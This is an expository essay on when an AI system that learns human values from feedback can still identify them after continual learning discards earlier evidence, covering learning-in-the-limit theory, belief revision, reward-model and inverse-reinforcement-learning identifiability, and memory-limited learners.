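# Identifying human values when continual learning discards earlier evidence

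## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In value learning, an AI system tries to infer what people want from evidence such as their ratings, corrections and choices, instead of from rules a programmer wrote in advance. Continual learning is training that continues as new data arrive, often after the developer has deleted the old data or stopped training on them. A system that does both may have to determine what a person values when only the latest part of the feedback is still available.

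Suppose an assistant hears in March that its user approves of fast work. In June it hears that the same user approves of careful work, and its developer trains it on the June feedback alone. The assistant may now conclude that the user wants care and has no interest in speed. Either the feedback from both months would still have been too little to show what the user values, or it would have been enough and the assistant made the mistake because it no longer had the March feedback.

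Some questions stay open however much evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives an example from neuropsychology. In 1994 the philosopher Clark Glymour asked whether any method could be sure of discovering how the modules of the mind connect, given exhaustive evidence about what healthy and brain-damaged people can and cannot do. He argued that no amount of such evidence can distinguish between some architectures. Jeffrey Bub answered in the same year that, under certain restrictive assumptions about the connections, a complete set of behavioural observations does reveal the structure. The answer therefore depended on which hypotheses one admitted. Identifying values raises the same problem, since two different reward functions can agree on every judgement a person could ever give.

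A learner can also fail with ample evidence and a perfect memory. The encyclopedia's example is a sceptic who wants to know whether all ravens are black but refuses to go beyond what the observations entail. If every raven is black, the sceptic never reaches a conclusion, while a bolder observer who guesses "all black" after the first bird is right from then on. Forgetting caused a failure only if some other learner that remembered all the evidence would have succeeded with the same hypotheses and evidence.

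### Streams and identification in the limit

A value hypothesis is a full candidate account of what a person values, such as a reward function or a list of the acts the person approves of. An observation is a single report, such as "approves of fast work", that is true under some hypotheses and false under others. O(h) is the set of observations that are true under hypothesis h. A stream is an endless sequence of observations o₁, o₂, o₃, … that the learner receives one at a time. A stream is sound for h if every observation in it belongs to O(h), and complete for h if every observation in O(h) appears in it.

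These definitions come from *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019), which states them in terms of possible worlds. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* also assumes that there are at most countably many hypotheses and that no two of them make exactly the same observations true. The second assumption removes Glymour's difficulty by counting two reward functions that agree on every possible judgement as one hypothesis.

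A stream is complete if every observable truth appears in it at least once. One approval of fast work in March is enough, even if the topic never comes up again. A learner that has discarded the March feedback would then have no later evidence of that approval, so some results require a recurring stream, in which every observable truth appears infinitely often. Real feedback can be unsound, as when a user clicks the wrong button, or incomplete, as when an assistant never tries careful work and so may never learn that the user would have approved of it. The definitions also assume that the person's values don't change. If the user really had stopped approving of fast work by June, training on the June feedback alone would have been sensible.

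In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed the standard of success that this field still uses, while studying how a learner could acquire a language from examples. A learner is a rule that turns each finite beginning of a stream into a guess. It identifies h in the limit if, on every sound and complete stream for h, there is a finite stage after which it always guesses h. It identifies a set of hypotheses if it does this for every member, and a set is identifiable if at least one learner identifies it. The question is posed for sets because any single hypothesis is trivial to identify. For example, an assistant that always guesses "speed only" identifies that hypothesis whatever evidence it receives.

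Gold's standard does not require the learner to know when it has found the right answer. Suppose the user approves only of fast work, and the assistant hears "fast, fast, fast" for years. It may have guessed "speed only" on the first day and been right ever since. But each finite stretch of that stream would look the same if the user also approved of careful work and had not yet shown it. If the assistant had to announce when it had found the right answer, then after enough reports of "fast" it would have to announce "speed only", and the next report could be "careful". William James's phrase for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows, is that "no bell tolls" when inquiry reaches the truth. One can prove that a method will eventually find the right answer and still never be sure that its current guess is right.

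Developers who want to cut storage costs have no general way to tell when old feedback can be safely deleted. In the example, the March report seems unnecessary once the assistant has guessed "speed only", but in June it becomes the only evidence that distinguishes a user who wants only care from one who wants both.

### Angluin's tell-tale condition

In 1980, Dana Angluin showed that a set of hypotheses is identifiable exactly when every hypothesis h in it has a tell-tale. A tell-tale is a finite set D of observations that are all true under h, chosen so that no other hypothesis g in the set of hypotheses both makes all of D true and has O(g) inside O(h). Once the learner has seen D, it can guess h without the risk that h is broader than the true hypothesis, because no narrower hypothesis in the set fits D.

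A small version of the assistant's case has the same structure as an example from Baltag and colleagues. In this version, every report is an approval, and there are three hypotheses.

| Value hypothesis | Observations true under it | Tell-tale |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | approves of fast work | approves of fast work |
| Care only | approves of careful work | approves of careful work |
| Both | approves of fast work; approves of careful work | both observations |

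The report "approves of fast work" is a sufficient tell-tale for "speed only". The hypothesis "both" also fits that report, but it is broader, and if it is true, a report of "careful" will eventually reveal it. A single report is not enough for "both". If the only report is "careful", the narrower hypothesis "care only" also fits, so a learner that chose "both" might be wrong, and no later report would correct it. The tell-tale for "both" therefore consists of two reports, one from March and one from June.

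The proof that tell-tales suffice shows what a successful learner has to remember. The learner numbers the hypotheses and, at each stage, guesses the first one whose tell-tale has appeared in full and which fits everything observed so far. Eventually the tell-tale of the true hypothesis appears, and no true report ever contradicts that hypothesis. From then on, the learner can guess wrongly only by choosing one of the finitely many hypotheses earlier in the list. If the tell-tale of such a rival has also appeared, the definition of a tell-tale ensures that the true hypothesis is not a narrower one inside the rival, so some observation is true under the true hypothesis and false under the rival. The stream is complete, so that observation will eventually arrive and rule out the rival. After finitely many rivals are ruled out, the guess stays correct.

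The proof of the converse uses what learning theorists call a locking sequence. If a learner identifies h, there must be a finite sequence of reports true under h after which it guesses h and no further reports true under h change that guess. Otherwise, one could keep inserting reports that change its guess and build a complete stream for h on which it never settles. The reports in the locking sequence form a tell-tale for h. If a narrower hypothesis g also fitted them, one could present the locking sequence followed by a complete stream for g. Every report would also be true under h, so the learner would stay on h and fail to identify g.

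Spending limits give an example where the condition fails. Suppose the hypotheses are "approves of any purchase up to n dollars", for every whole number n, and "approves of any purchase whatever". The reports are again approvals only. Any finite set of approved purchases has a largest member, m dollars, so "up to m dollars" fits the set and is narrower than "any purchase whatever". The unlimited hypothesis therefore has no tell-tale. Now suppose a learner can identify every hypothesis that has a limit. If it receives only reports of one-dollar purchases, it must eventually guess "up to one dollar". The reports then switch to two-dollar purchases until it guesses "up to two dollars", and so on. The resulting stream is sound and complete for the unlimited hypothesis, but the learner keeps changing its mind forever. The whole infinite stream singles out one hypothesis, but more storage would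 not help the learner, because it has only ever received a finite part of the stream.

Either of two small changes makes the problem solvable. If the unlimited hypothesis is dropped, the learner can identify any of the others by guessing that the limit is the largest purchase approved so far. If that hypothesis is kept, the user can report disapprovals as well as approvals. The learner then guesses that any purchase is allowed until the first refusal, and afterwards guesses a limit one dollar below the smallest amount refused. Baltag and colleagues prove more generally that every countable set of hypotheses is identifiable if the negation of every observation is also an observation. In theory, then, a thumbs-down button can greatly help a learner identify what a user values.

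If the learner is a computer program, tell-tales must not only exist but also be computable. *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (2026) gives this version of Angluin's result for families in which a program can check whether a given observation belongs to a given hypothesis. Such a family is learnable if and only if some procedure can list the members of a tell-tale for each hypothesis. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) gives the learner an oracle that supplies the tell-tales, and notes that identification is impossible without that access. Letting the learner name several candidates at once makes more collections identifiable, but not all of them. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) finds, for each k, a collection that can be identified with k +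 1 guesses at a time but not with k.

### The plausibility order

Angluin's learner checks every guess against everything observed so far. A learner without that record has to keep the effect of old evidence in some other form. Belief revision, the branch of logic that studies how beliefs should change under new information, offers one such form, called a plausibility order. It ranks all the hypotheses from most to least believable, with ties allowed, and the learner's current belief is whatever ranks highest.

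The ranking has a basis in the standard theory of belief revision, the AGM model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* traces to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The model's postulates for rational revision are to accept the new report, stay consistent, and give up no more than necessary. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) restates a theorem of Katsuno and Mendelzon that connects these postulates to rankings. A way of revising beliefs satisfies the postulates exactly when, for each body of beliefs, there is a ranking under which the new belief is always the most plausible of the hypotheses that fit the new report.

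The starting order of the hypotheses can determine which one the learner ends up with. If "both" is ranked first, a user who approves only of fast work will never give the learner a reason to drop it, because every approval of fast work also fits "both". The narrower hypotheses therefore have to be ranked above it.

Suppose the assistant now starts with the hypotheses ranked "speed only", "care only", "both", from most to least plausible. In March it hears "fast" and continues to believe "speed only". In June it hears "careful", which doesn't fit "speed only", so it moves to the most plausible hypothesis that does fit. If the March report moved "care only" below "both", the assistant correctly believes "both". If the March report left the ranking unchanged because it was unsurprising, the assistant believes "care only". The two versions look the same from outside until June, because both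 believe "speed only". The AGM postulates govern single revisions and, as Aravanis notes, give little guidance on sequences of them, so they don't determine how the March report should affect the ranking.

### Three kinds of forgetting

The word "forgetting" covers at least three different events, and they have very different consequences for identification.

A learner can delete the raw data without losing anything relevant to its question if it keeps a full summary, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic. In the spending-limit example, if the hypotheses don't include unlimited spending, the learner needs only the largest approved purchase and can delete ten years of receipts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less obvious example. An observer knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite sample refutes either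 hypothesis, but the observer eventually settles on the true one by switching whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour. To follow this rule, the observer needs to keep only a running count of each colour and the current guess. However, a summary that is full for one question may not be full for another, since the largest approved purchase doesn't show whether the user has grown more generous over the years.

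Philosophers have questioned whether it is rational to keep a belief after losing the grounds for it. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz argues that agents whose evidence deteriorates over time should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported, even when their later evidence no longer supports them, because giving up those beliefs would foreseeably make the agents less accurate. On that view, the assistant is not irrational to rely in June on a conclusion from March that it can no longer document.

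Overwriting, where new evidence changes the stored state and destroys information from earlier evidence, is worse. For example, an assistant might store one guess and replace it with whatever the latest report most directly suggests, such as "speed only" after "fast" and "care only" after "careful". If the user approves of both but never mentions speed again after March, the assistant ends on "care only" and stays there, even though the stream is sound and complete. If the user keeps mentioning both, the assistant switches between the two guesses forever. Another assistant that also stores a single guess can identify all three hypotheses if it moves to "both" when it holds "speed only" and hears "careful", or holds "care only" and hears "fast", so the size of the memory doesn't cause the failure in this example.

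A neural network trained on one task after another tends to get worse at the earlier ones, because old and new lessons share the same parameters. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argues that continual learning updates the same weights that store a model's training to refuse harmful requests, so a model that can lose old skills could lose that training too.

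A learner may also delete hypotheses permanently. After "fast" it deletes "care only", after "careful" it deletes "speed only", and "both" remains. This is an excellent way to remember evidence as long as every report is true, because the list of remaining hypotheses reflects everything the evidence has excluded, and the true hypothesis is never deleted. But suppose a user who wants only speed accidentally presses "approve" on a slow, careful draft. The assistant deletes "speed only", and no later evidence can bring it back, because the assistant no longer has that hypothesis to consider. An overwriting learner loses evidence but may recover when the evidence appears again, whereas a learner that has deleted the true hypothesis would need someone to restore it.

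### Where the answer has to come from

Nobody seems to have asked explicitly when a system that learns human values and discards its earlier evidence can still identify those values, so the answer has to be assembled from separate literatures. The closest work combines two of these literatures at a time. Aravanis models the training of small neural networks with binary inputs and outputs as a sequence of belief revisions. This connects rankings to network training but does not address whether the training arrives at the truth. Conversely, *Iterated Belief Change as Learning*, by Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, turns a class of belief-change rules into a learning model for binary classification.

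In *Understanding Catastrophic Interference*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) treat catastrophic forgetting as an identification problem, which is the closest in wording to the question here. They compare a model that has seen only the tasks so far with an ideal model trained on all of them, and measure forgetting by the difference in how well the two fit the data. They prove that the hidden variables the two models share can be recovered under conditions such as smooth and invertible mappings. They aim for agreement with the ideal model, but whether that model has a person's values right depends on what a complete record of human feedback can establish.

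## What human feedback can identify when nothing is forgotten

Even a learner that keeps every report it has received cannot identify some facts about a person's values. A forgetful learner can't do better, because a learner with the full record could always work out what the forgetful one would have guessed. How much a learner can identify from the full record depends on the kind of feedback. Most theorems on the subject assume unlimited data, so if a user picks one draft over another 88% of the time, the learner eventually knows that figure exactly.

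### Comparisons between answers

Developers usually train a reward model, which scores how good an output is, on comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard statistical account of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that the person prefers answer A to answer B is

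P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. A gap of 2 means that the person picks the better answer 88% of the time, and a gap of 0.1 means about 52%. Rewards of 1 and 3 produce the same choices as rewards of 101 and 103.

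The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, since each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to the rewards leaves every preference probability unchanged. This is harmless if the assistant only has to find the best answer to a given prompt, but it matters if the assistant can influence which prompts come up, because the comparisons don't show whether the user would rather have a good piece of code or a good holiday plan.

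Even within one prompt, the comparisons have to link the answers together. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the loser to the winner. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that the rewards have a unique best fit, up to a constant, if one can follow arrows from any answer to any other. If one answer won every time, raising its reward would always improve the fit, so no finite reward would be best. In language-model training almost every answer is new, so the reward model has to generalise from features of the answers. It can learn a feature's weight only from pairs whose answers differ in that feature. If the two drafts in every pair are equally long, no number of comparisons will show whether the user likes long drafts.

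The user's mistakes help the learner estimate how much better one draft is than another. Someone who always picked the better draft would do so whether the gap was 2 or 0.1, so the learner would find out only the order of the drafts. The order isn't enough when the assistant has to choose between a safe draft and a gamble on a better one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons narrow down the reward function more than noiseless ones do. They add that this advantage depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

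One alternative is to ask people how strongly they prefer one option to another. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such graded comparisons recover the reward up to a constant factor if the learner's model can represent the true reward and the comparisons are suitably chosen. When the reward is linear in its features, this takes about one more comparison than there are features, though practical datasets will probably need significantly more, according to the paper.

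People also judge some answers more consistently than others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer a normally distributed reward with its own mean and spread. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because multiplying all the means and spreads by the same factor doesn't change the choice probabilities. A second kind of label solves this by placing each answer relative to two fixed thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". The probabilities of clearing the two thresholds determine the answer's mean and spread.

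Pooling several people's feedback hides more information. Suppose half of the users rank three drafts A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote then splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common, so a record with one anonymous comparison per user can't distinguish the two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports Qin and colleagues' general result that pairwise preferences cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. A similar limit can arise when one person weighs several objectives. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the data identify the aggregate utility, which is weaker than identifying each objective.

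### Behaviour and the rewards that would explain it

A learner can also watch what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised all the rewards under which a given way of behaving is optimal. Let R list the reward of each state of the world. Let P₁ contain the probabilities of moving from state to state when the person acts as observed, and let Pₐ contain the probabilities under some other action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next step relative to the present one. The behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every alternative a,

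(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from each state by continuing the observed behaviour. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from that behaviour leads to a higher expected total, which is how Oh derives it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inequalities like these almost always allow a region of reward functions rather than a single one. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because a person who wants nothing has no reason to behave differently. If two reward functions satisfy them, so does their sum.

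Skalse and colleagues worked out the size of the region for many kinds of evidence. Their method is to ask which changes to the true reward function would leave the evidence exactly as it was. The most important such change is potential shaping, which replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state. The change amounts to paying a bonus on entering a state and taking it back on leaving. Over a whole course of events the terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state. Every plan from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of plans stays the same.

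| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the choices of someone who acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| All the choices of someone who acts well but noisily | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible results of an action while the average stays the same |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of events | Potential shaping with equal Φ in all starting states; rewards for events that can never be reached |
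| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of events | Rewards for impossible events |
| Choices between lotteries over complete courses of events | As for noisy comparisons of complete courses, and also the scale of the rewards |

Noisy comparisons of fragments do best because they can set one single step against doing nothing at all. Few real datasets contain such comparisons.

How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on how the developer will use the reward. If the assistant will work in the same environment, most of these sources leave open only differences that don't affect which actions are best. In a new environment, those differences can matter a great deal. Suppose that a submitted draft is accepted half the time and rejected otherwise. Rewards of 1 for either result have the same average as 100 for acceptance and −98 for rejection, so the user would make the same choices about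 submitting in both cases. If the chance of acceptance rises to 90%, submitting is still worth 1 under the first pair of rewards but 80.2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on results in this way, the learned reward may be essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a robust method for using data that fit several rewards.

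### When the learner doesn't know how people err

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows how a person gets from values to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into a way of behaving. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The learner knows the person's policy π, meaning what they would do in every possible situation, and has to find a pair with p(R) = π.

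Every reward function R passes this test, because one can pair it with a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. A user who always works carefully may want care and be good at achieving it, or may want speed and be systematically bad at achieving it. More observation doesn't help, since the learner already knows everything the user would do.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, does not rule out absurd pairs, because some of them are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. One absurd pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that just follows π. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Any pair that fits must generate π, so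 no pair can be much shorter than π, and these absurd pairs are only slightly longer. A pair that people would recognise as reasonable has to contain a great deal of detail about human error, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The last step is the weak point, and Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture. They support it with qualitative arguments, such as the long failure to find a simple method for separating wants from errors. But if people really do work by having wants and pursuing them imperfectly, the shortest program for human behaviour might still include a long description of their biases. The absurd pairs would then be a little longer than the reasonable one, because each adds something to a program for π.

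Their argument about signs doesn't need that step. They reverse every reward in the true pair (p, R) and replace p with a planner that reverses its input before doing what p would have done. The two reversals cancel, so the new pair produces the same behaviour and is about as simple as the true one. An assistant that adopted −R as its goal would work against its user, whereas two cancelling minus signs in a physics theory would do no harm, because the predictions would be the same.

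Assumptions about human error solve the problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that they are necessary. If the learner assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, it can rule out the reversed account. If it assumes Bradley–Terry noise, it can calculate the differences in reward from the choice frequencies. These assumptions have to come from outside the data, and false ones lead the learner to wrong conclusions. For example, a user may put off every tedious task until the night before the deadline without enjoying working at night. A learner that treats all error as random noise will still take the repeated choice as evidence that they enjoy it.

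Other kinds of evidence help only if the learner makes further assumptions. The learner could ask the user, but the answers are also behaviour, which π already includes, so it would have to assume that people are mostly honest and accurate about what they want. The learner could also look at how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds strong cards at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he will win. Her move is the same in both cases, but the algorithm in her head is different. To use that difference, the learner would have to assume which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's confidence.

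The same sign ambiguity occurs in preference data. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each annotator of unknown reliability a trust parameter, which can be negative for someone who tends to pick the worse answer. The comparisons then determine the rewards only up to an added constant and a scale factor, which may be negative. Flipping the signs of all the rewards and all the trust parameters therefore fits the data equally well. In the paper's method, the starting values of the rewards determine which of the two solutions training reaches.

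### What a second environment adds

Suppose, then, that the form of human error is known. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask how much behaviour reveals about a person who chooses every action with some probability and better actions more often. Let f(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) the probability that state s′ follows. The number λ measures how random the person's choices are. The value v(s) is the total that the person can expect from state s onwards, which includes a bonus for keeping their choices varied. The probability of choosing a in s is then

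π(a|s) = exp[(f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) − v(s)) / λ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

The learner can observe π and T but not v. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of v, with one number for each state, gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed behaviour. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the behaviour provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free, one for each state.

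A small example has two states and two actions. A user's code is either sound or shaky. Each week the user works carefully, which leaves the code sound the following week, or works fast, which leaves it shaky. Let H be how much more reward the user gets from careful work than from fast work, and G how much more from a week with sound code than from a week with shaky code. If λ = 1, the logarithm of the odds that the user works carefully is

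H + γG,

because careful work brings H now and G a week later, at a discount. In March the user expects to look after the code for some time, and γ is 0.75. The learner observes careful work 88% of the time, so the log-odds are 2. It knows that H + 0.75G = 2, but it can't tell whether the user enjoys careful work or only puts up with it for the sake of sound code. The trade-off between H and G is one of the two free numbers, and the other is a constant added to all the rewards.

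In June the user is about to hand the code to someone else. Next week now matters less to the user, so γ is 0.25. The user works carefully half the time, so H + 0.25G = 0. Subtracting this from the March equation gives 0.5G = 2, so G = 4 and H = −1. The user mildly dislikes careful work but strongly wants sound code.

| Value hypothesis | H (careful work) | G (sound code) | Careful in March | Careful in June |
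|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys careful work | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Puts up with it for sound code | −1 | 4 | 88% | 50% |
| Is indifferent to both | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The distinction affects predictions about new situations. If a new tool kept the code sound however the user worked, only H would matter, and the user would work carefully about 27% of the time. A learner that had settled on "enjoys careful work" after March would still predict 88%.

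In the general case, the learner writes the reward equation once for each environment and subtracts. The reward is the same in both, so it drops out and leaves

λ log[π(a|s) / π̃(a|s)] = γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) ṽ(s′) − v(s) + ṽ(s),

where the tildes mark the second environment. The left side is known, and the right side is linear in the unknown values v and ṽ. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

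w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′), for all s and a,

holds only when at least one of w and w̃ is the same in every state. In that case, if any reward function fits both sets of behaviour, it is unique up to an added constant. The coding example passes the test. Let d and d̃ be the differences in w and w̃ between sound and shaky code. Comparing the two states gives d = d̃, while comparing the two actions gives 0.75d = 0.25d̃, so both differences are zero. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the condition from another direction. Identification fails if one can shape the same reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second, neither of them trivial, and get identical functions.

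Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on a random problem with ten states and five actions. They gave the learner the exact behaviour for a discount factor of 0.95 and started it from six random points. It reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly each time, but the rewards it found were wrong. When they also gave it the behaviour for a discount factor of 0.25, it consistently recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

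The two environments also have to differ enough to give an accurate estimate of G. In the coding example, G is the difference between the two log-odds divided by the difference between the two discount factors. An error of 0.1 in the first difference changes the estimate of G by 0.2. If the discount factors had been 0.75 and 0.70, the same error would have changed the estimate by 2, half of G's true value. A second environment also doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. A user with H = 1 and G = −4 who always leaned towards the worse option would behave exactly like the user in the example in both months.

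### Evidence that works only in combination

In the coding example, neither month's record alone can identify what the user values, however much data it contains. The March record narrows the possibilities to one line of pairs (H, G), the June record narrows them to another, and the answer is the point where the lines cross. A learner that overwrites what it learned from March when it trains on June is left with only H + 0.25G = 0. It may well conclude that the user is indifferent to everything, which fits the June data perfectly. That error would be due to forgetting, because a learner with both records would have found the answer.

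Such combinations are common in reward learning. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together leave strictly less undetermined than either does alone if each settles something the other leaves open. Suppose a user compares drafts A and B in March and drafts B and C in June. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between A and C is the sum of the two gaps, so a learner that has lost the March gap can no longer place A relative to B or C. The old evidence can also be very small. If annotators of unknown reliability compare every draft in June, their answers leave two possible rankings, one the reverse of the other. A trusted person's comparison of a single pair in March, repeated often enough to rule out a slip, would decide between them. A developer who deleted the March result because it covered only one pair out of thousands would lose the sign of every reward.

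The learner can avoid this without storing the raw record. The theorem of Cao and colleagues uses only the two policies and a description of the two environments, so in the coding example the learner could delete every report from March and keep the log-odds of 2 and the discount factor of 0.75. It could instead keep any one reward function that fits March, even a wrong one, along with the description of the March environment, because it could recompute the March policy from the two. Without the description, it couldn't tell which other rewards would have fitted March equally well. If it adjusts the stored reward until it fits June, as learners that fit one batch at a time do, the result may no longer fit March.

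All of these combinations assume that the user wanted the same things in both months. Otherwise, the two lines would belong to different values, and the point where they cross might describe neither. If the values stay the same and the March conditions return, for instance when the user takes on another long project, a learner that then overwrites what it learned in June still has only one line at a time.

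## A learner that keeps only its latest guess

A learner that deletes its old feedback may still have the conclusion it drew from that feedback. The simplest formal model of this is the memory-limited learner, which works out each guess from its previous guess and the newest observation alone. If hₙ is the guess after n observations, then

hₙ₊₁ = M(hₙ, oₙ₊₁)

for some fixed rule M. The literature also calls such learners iterative or incremental.

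How much evidence a guess can preserve depends on the hypotheses available to the learner. Suppose the user approves of only finitely many acts, and every finite set of acts is a hypothesis. The learner can guess exactly the acts the user has approved so far and add each new one as it comes. Its guess then records everything it has heard, so it loses nothing by deleting the reports.

A learner can also store information in the way it writes its guess. "Speed only" and "speed only, version 17" may be two names for the same hypothesis, with the 17 standing for some earlier reports. If the name could keep changing forever, the learner could store the whole record in it, and the memory limit would have no effect. The standard definition therefore requires the learner to settle on one name as well as one hypothesis. Until then, it can use spare names as memory. *Incremental Concept Learning for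 Bounded Data Mining* (Case, Jain and colleagues, 1999) shows that this sometimes lets a memory-limited learner identify more.

### Four histories and three guesses

Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* that three hypotheses are enough to defeat a memory-limited learner without spare names. In their example, adapted here to the fast and careful work from earlier, a user approves of an endless supply of routine tasks and also of fast work, careful work or both. The learner's stored guess must be "speed only", "care only" or "both".

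The learner may have heard "fast", "careful", both or neither, and it needs a different guess after each of these four histories. If "fast" and "careful" led to the same guess, and only routine tasks followed, the learner would end with the same answer for two users with different values. If "fast" and "neither" led to the same guess, and the learner then heard "careful" followed only by routine tasks, it would again end with the same answer after both histories, although the right answer would be "both" after the first and "care only" after the second. Similar examples show that no other pair of histories can share a guess. Since only three guesses are available, at least two histories must share one, so the learner cannot always end with the right answer.

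A fourth value, such as "heard neither yet", solves the problem, because the learner's state then records which of the two reports has arrived. Few real systems would lack the space for it. Still, the example shows that a set of hypotheses can be trivial to identify from the full record but impossible to identify for a learner that stores only one hypothesis from the set.

### A failure that spare names cannot cure

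Every memory-limited learner fails on a textbook example, no matter how many names it has for each hypothesis. Suppose an assistant can do an endless list of numbered jobs for its user. Each job j also has a marker, here the report that the user approves of being asked before the assistant does job j. All reports are approvals.

| Value hypothesis | What the user approves of |
|---|---|
| No questions | every job |
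| Either way on j | every job; being asked about job j |
| Ask first on j | every job except j; being asked about job j |

The table has one "either way" and one "ask first" hypothesis for every job. A learner with the full record identifies all of them. It guesses "no questions" until the user approves of being asked about some job j. It then searches the record for an approval of job j itself. If it finds one, the answer is "either way on j". If not, it guesses "ask first on j" and changes to "either way on j" if one arrives later.

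Suppose a memory-limited learner identifies "no questions". As in the proof of Angluin's theorem, it must have a locking sequence for that hypothesis. Here, a locking sequence is a finite run σ of approved jobs after which the learner guesses "no questions" under some name g and keeps that name whatever further jobs the user approves.

The argument that locking sequences exist still holds if the learner has already heard some approvals, so any finite run of approved jobs, even one that gives the learner a good start, can be extended into a locking sequence.

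Since σ is finite, it leaves out some job j. Suppose job j is sending out invoices, and the user approves of it immediately after σ. The locked learner still guesses g. It has no other memory, so it is in exactly the state it was in before it heard about the invoices. Compare two streams:

- σ, then "approves of job j", then "approves of being asked about job j", then every job except j;
- σ, then "approves of being asked about job j", then every job except j.

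The first stream is sound and complete for "either way on j", and the second for "ask first on j". In both streams, the learner holds g when the report about being asked arrives, so it makes the same new guess. The later reports are also the same in both streams, so if the learner settles on an answer, it settles on the same one for both users, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

A learner that keeps only its latest guess can get locked into that guess. In *Variants of iterative learning*, Lange and Grieser (2006) use the term "locking hypothesis" for a correct guess that the learner keeps after any report that is true under it. Once the learner holds such a guess, it can't learn anything more until a report contradicts it. This argument doesn't cover revision methods that store more than the current guess. If a method stores a plausibility order, which ranks the possible guesses,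 an approval of job j could change the lower part of the order while "no questions" stayed at the top.

The learner can at least choose which mistake to make. If it always moves to "ask first on j", it will sometimes ask users unnecessarily, but it won't send invoices against anyone's wishes. This is a sensible design for an assistant, but it still doesn't identify what the user values.

### Streams in which the evidence comes back

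The learner fails because the user approves of job j only once, before the subject of being asked comes up. On a recurring stream, the learner could move to "ask first on j" when it receives the marker, and then to "either way on j" when the approval is repeated. If that approval never comes on such a stream, "ask first on j" is right.

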